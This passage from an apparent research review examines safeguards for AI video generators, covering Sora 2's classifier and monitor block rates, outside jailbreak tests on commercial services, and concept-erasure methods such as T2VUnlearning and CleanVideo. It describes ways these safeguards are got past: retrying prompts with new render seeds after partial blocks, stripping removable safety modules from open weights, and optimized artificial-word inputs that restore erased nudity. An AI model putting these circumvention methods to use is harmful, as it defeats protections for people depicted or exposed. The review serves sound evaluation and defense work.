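| TrajShield | 300 descriptions of everyday activities |
| CleanVideo | General prompts, and objects and styles other than the removed one |
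| T2VUnlearning | Objects and faces other than the removed one |
| CLEAR | Objects and styles other than the removed one |

For the last three, over-blocking can even raise the score on an ordinary nudity test. CleanVideo's training examples, for instance, turn a man stepping out of a shower into a man wrapped in a towel. An art teacher who asked for a life drawing class would probably get a clothed model, and the nudity detector would count it as a success.

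None of the measurements above covers medical video. A written exemption for medical content helps only partly. Sun and colleagues' policy for the VPA-Guard benchmark permits educational, medical and prevention-oriented content if it is non-graphic, has suitable context and gives no instructions for causing harm. A film about recognizing a stroke would qualify, but a surgical training video might not, because it has to show the operation.

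## Evidence from commercial services and openly released models

A company that runs a video generator controls the whole pipeline and could use any of the defenses described so far. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of which ones it uses and how well they work. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI and concern Sora 2, which it closed in April 2026. OpenAI plans to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, but a revived service might use different safeguards.

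### OpenAI's figures for Sora 2

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after generation. Classifiers examined the prompt and any uploaded image, and blocked flagged requests before they reached the video model. After generation, other models examined the clip's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. These models included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", which OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users it believed were under 18.

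The card mentions no detector that checks the unfinished video, and no guidance or steering. The reasoning monitor is closest to a video-level guardrail. OpenAI does not disclose how many frames the monitor received or whether they were in order, so it is unclear whether it could detect harm that depends on the order of frames. The transcript covers speech, which the purely visual guardrails miss, but it would not capture a scream or a threatening tone.

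To test these checks, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from its testers and ran them through a version of Sora 2 built to comply with every request. OpenAI graded the resulting clips and then ran its production checks on them.

| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
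| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

These rates cover only the output checks. The prompt filter would have stopped some of the unsafe requests earlier, and presumably some harmless ones too.

The harmless clips seem to come from the same adversarial prompts, so ordinary clips probably cause fewer false alarms. If the rates for violence held in use and one clip in 1,000 were violent, the checks would block more than 30 harmless clips for each violent one. They would miss about one violent clip in 20, so a user who kept trying could get one through. OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips per category, so the margins of error are unknown.

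### Outside tests

Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that OpenAI's public explanation of its safeguards is not an independent assessment. In outside tests for the TrajShield study, Zou and colleagues sent unsafe T2VSafetyBench prompts to commercial generators. Without TrajShield, they counted 91.6% of attempts on Sora 2 and 69.4% on Google's Veo 3.1 as successful. If a blocked request counted as a failed attempt, Sora 2's own safeguards stopped at most 8.4% of these prompts.

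Both results could be accurate if the two groups meant different things by "unsafe". OpenAI applied its own policies in six categories, while T2VSafetyBench has 14. OpenAI's rules may have allowed some of the clips that Zou and colleagues counted as unsafe. OpenAI may also have set different thresholds for its app and its API. To test these explanations, someone would have to run OpenAI's checks and an outside judge on the same clips under the same written policy, which only OpenAI could arrange.

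The VPA-Guard study gives a rough measure of how often other services refuse. If its attack success rates count every request a service didn't refuse, Veo 3.1 without the added defense refused about 25% of the image-to-video attacks and Hailuo 2.3 about 19%. Kling 2.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Alibaba's Wan 2.7 refused almost none.

Regulators can obtain information that researchers can't, such as the reports and audits that xAI and X promised after the Canadian investigation of Grok.

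### What a blocked request reveals

Outside testers can rarely tell which safeguard caused a refusal. The prompt filter may have stopped the request, or the service may have generated the clip and then blocked it. A researcher who measures only refusals can't know whether a video checker works well or hardly ever runs.

Developers who use Google's Veo can tell whether a filter blocked the prompt or the generated video. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for Veo, an error message about the prompt means that the input triggered a filter. If Veo returns fewer clips than the developer requested, a filter has blocked some of the output. Numerical support codes identify the category of blocked content, such as violence, hate or celebrities. A developer who requests four clips and receives two therefore knows that the prompt passed and a filter blocked two clips.

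An attacker learns the same thing and can conclude that the prompt is worth retrying with new render seeds. The codes don't show which classifier flagged the output, how high its score was or which frame triggered it.

A developer can misread a block even when Veo returns an error code. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a developer complained that Veo would not animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson walking on a forest path. Google's own image model had made the picture, and the developer had chosen the setting that allows people of all ages. The developer called the block a false positive, but the error code belongs to Google's category for children, which also covers requests rejected because the project is not on an approved list. Veo may have blocked the request because the project was not approved to generate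 videos of children, rather than because it misjudged the picture.

Another forum post, *Veo 3.1 Fast*, asks whether Google charges for a clip that it generates and then blocks, because the documentation didn't explain this. If it does, developers pay for clips they lose to the output filter's false alarms.

Google's published results are harder to use than OpenAI's. The *Veo 2 Model Card* reports "low violation rates" when filters check both inputs and outputs, a description that cannot be compared with a percentage. Google DeepMind's model card for a newer generator, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists deliberate misuse and failures during harmless use as two concerns.

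Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a new version of that Google generator on November 5, which generates clips of up to 15 seconds. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 15-second clip would be about two seconds apart, so a checker designed for four-second clips would need almost four times as many frames to be equally thorough.

### Safeguards that anyone can leave out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model with their own code. Most defenses in the research literature are additions to the code that runs a model, and they leave the model itself unchanged.

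| Defense | What it consists of | Is the original model still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Variable Defense | Separate classifiers that the sampling code calls | Yes |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE | Extra calculations during sampling | Yes |
| REINS | A stored vector that the code adds at one layer | Yes |
| CleanVideo | Small trained modules between frozen layers | Yes |
| T2VUnlearning | Trained adapters after the attention layers | Yes, if the adapters are separate from the weights |
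| Filtered training data | No addition, because the model never trained on the removed clips | No |

Leaving out one of the first three requires no machine learning expertise and can make generation faster, since classifiers and extra predictions take time.

Kundu and colleagues propose steering open-weight models with REINS, which helps only people who choose to run it. These include companies that host open models for paying customers. Like OpenAI and Google, they can keep the defense in place because their customers can't change the code. The maker of a classroom animation app can also add steering or a detector without training a video model. The EU's new ban on tools for undressing people gives companies that sell there a legal reason to add such defenses.

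Safe defaults also help users such as teachers and small studios, who may want to avoid unexpected nudity or gore. Such defaults would probably stop some casual misuse too, since many users never edit the code they download. Developers often leave it to others to add them, as happened with the streaming generator Self-Forcing.

### Training a concept out of the model

A safeguard in the weights would be harder to remove. The most direct way to build one is to exclude harmful clips from the training data, but Ye and colleagues describe retraining an existing video model on filtered data as extremely expensive. Filtering at a later stage of training may achieve little. It did not stop Self-Forcing from following unsafe requests, presumably because that model started from Wan's weights.

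Concept erasure is a cheaper alternative that trains a finished model to stop producing one thing. T2VUnlearning, the method that Ye and colleagues designed, builds the effect of a negative prompt into the model. It first uses the original model to compute a target that points away from the concept $c$:

$$v_{\text{neg}}=v(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl(v(x_t,c)-v(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

$v$ is the model's velocity prediction and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. Training then adjusts the adapters until the model's prediction for a prompt about $c$ matches $v_{\text{neg}}$. Suppose the original model predicts 0.1 for one number in the latent with no prompt and 0.3 with the concept. With $\eta=3$, the target is $0.1-3\times0.2=-0.5$, so after training, a prompt that names the concept pushes the video away from it.

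Training on only the concept's name didn't work well. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained this way to erase beagles could still generate one if the prompt put the dog on a grassy lawn. They therefore used a language model to write detailed training prompts. Those prompts risked erasing lawns as well, so the researchers limited the changes to patches that attend strongly to the concept's words. For HunyuanVideo, they also trained the model to preserve its ability to generate a related concept, such as "person" when erasing nudity.

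On the detailed prompts, erasure reduced the share of frames with nudity from 57.1% to 19.7% on CogVideoX-2B and from 61.8% to 16.5% on CogVideoX-5B.

CleanVideo changes the hidden state $h$ along a few chosen directions, given by the rows of a matrix $R$:

$$h'=h+R^{\top}\bigl(g\,(Ah+b-Rh)\bigr),\qquad g=g_{\text{picture}}\times g_{\text{step}}\times g_{\text{prompt}}$$

$Rh$ is the hidden state's current value along these directions, and $Ah+b$ is the value learned in training for a safe substitute, such as a clothed person. Each of the three gates lies between 0 and 1. For a single direction with a value of 4 and a target of 1, three gates of 0.9 give $g=0.73$ and move the value to about 1.8. If the prompt gate falls to 0.1, $g$ is only 0.08 and the value stays near 3.8. One low gate therefore leaves the video almost unchanged, which is why CleanVideo does relatively little damage to harmless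 requests.

Averaging over frames can make erasure look more complete than it is. Liao and colleagues also counted a video as a failure if the erased object appeared in any sampled frame. By this measure, CleanVideo failed on 8% to 17% of videos and T2VUnlearning on 28% to 36%, depending on the generator. On CogVideoX-2B, the object appeared in an average of only 1.4% and 4.4% of frames, respectively. The two tests must have used different clips or detector settings, though, because the undefended model showed the object in 83.8% of frames but 73% of videos, which would otherwise be impossible.

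Liao and colleagues say that CleanVideo offers no security against someone who removes its modules. T2VUnlearning has the same weakness if a developer distributes its adapters separately. Merging the adapters into the model's weights would prevent their removal, but people could still use the original model. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo were public before anyone published erased versions of them, so someone who wants the erased concept can download the originals. To prevent this, a developer would have to erase the concept before first releasing the weights.

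### What remains after erasure

Even a merged change might hide a concept without removing it. Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested this in *PROBE* by searching for an artificial word, a vector used in place of ordinary text, that would bring the concept back. They left all of the erased model's weights unchanged. The search used clips of the concept from the original model as a guide and took up to about ten hours on one graphics card.

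The table gives the nudity rate measured by the NudeNet detector. The second figure in each pair is the rate with the artificial word.

| Generator | No erasure | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1% | 42.8% → 56.2% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 19.6% → 28.9% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1% | 47.1% → 61.8% | 38.5% → 58.3% | 11.1% → 12.4% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3% | 56.1% → 65.3% | 45.8% → 51.7% | 18.6% → 31.3% |

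Nudity returned to its original level on both CogVideoX models with negative prompts and SAFREE, which is unsurprising because neither method changes the weights. The artificial word restored about a quarter of the nudity that T2VUnlearning's training had removed from CogVideoX-2B and Wan. On CogVideoX-5B it restored 3%, which may be due to chance because the experiments used a single random seed.

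Xie and colleagues conclude that current erasure methods suppress a concept without removing it from the model. The evidence supports a weaker claim. All three generators still produced some nudity after T2VUnlearning, but even with the artificial word, the rate was about half the original or less.

The source of the recovered nudity is also unclear. Xie and colleagues reason that the information must already have been in the weights, because the weights did not change. But developers originally used artificial words to teach image generators new things, such as the look of one person's toy, by combining features the generator already knew. A search might similarly build nudity from what a model knows about skin and bodies. Running the same search on a model that never learned the concept would show how much of the recovery depends on leftover knowledge.

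The evidence for objects and faces is weaker. With T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B, the artificial words raised the average recognition rate for ten erased objects from 7.4% to 10.3%, compared with 56.2% before erasure. But human raters gave these clips lower scores for showing the object, 0.52 instead of 0.70. Their scores for erased faces also fell on both CogVideoX models. The raters often disagreed (κ between 0.21 and 0.46), but their scores do not support the classifier's finding that the objects had reappeared. For nudity on Wan with SAFREE, by contrast, the human score rose from 0.70 to 1.27, about the same as for the original model.

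Xie and colleagues also describe a failure specific to video, in which an erased concept is absent from early frames and returns later. Their curves for a parachute rise and fall within a clip, but the effect is very small for nudity. With a negative prompt on CogVideoX-2B, the average nudity detection score was 0.26 and varied by only about 0.01 from frame to frame, so a checker would have had almost the same chance of finding nudity anywhere in those clips.

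Ordinary text is much less effective than an artificial word at restoring erased content. An older method that searches for prompts raised the nudity rate on the erased CogVideoX-2B only from 19.6% to 20.5%. Users of a hosted service can submit text, and often images or video, but normally not an artificial word, because that requires direct access to the model. Erasure may therefore protect a hosted service better than it protects published weights. The optimized prompts that Liao and colleagues used against T2VUnlearning were more successful, but finding them also required access to the model's internals.

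Besides searching for inputs, someone who has the weights can train the model further on new clips, which could restore an erased concept or teach one that the original developer had filtered out of the training data. *PROBE* does not measure how many clips or how much computing time this would take. Its recovery rates are best read as a lower limit on what someone with the weights could achieve.

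### Tracing misuse

The provider of a hosted service has the prompts and finished clips, which can reveal misuse, and it can suspend accounts. In the Grok study, even researchers outside the company, Fontana and colleagues, could count sexualized images because the conversations were public. A person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves the developer no such record, and the developer may know only how often people have downloaded the model.

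Estimates of misuse have to start from harmful clips that people find, and it is often hard to tell which model made them. OpenAI attached a record of origin to Sora's clips, put a visible moving watermark on downloads and kept internal tools for recognizing its own output. Someone running an open model can leave out such marks as easily as they can leave out a detector. Counts of abusive AI video may therefore mix clips from open and closed models, and a low count for one open model may only mean that investigators could not identify its output.
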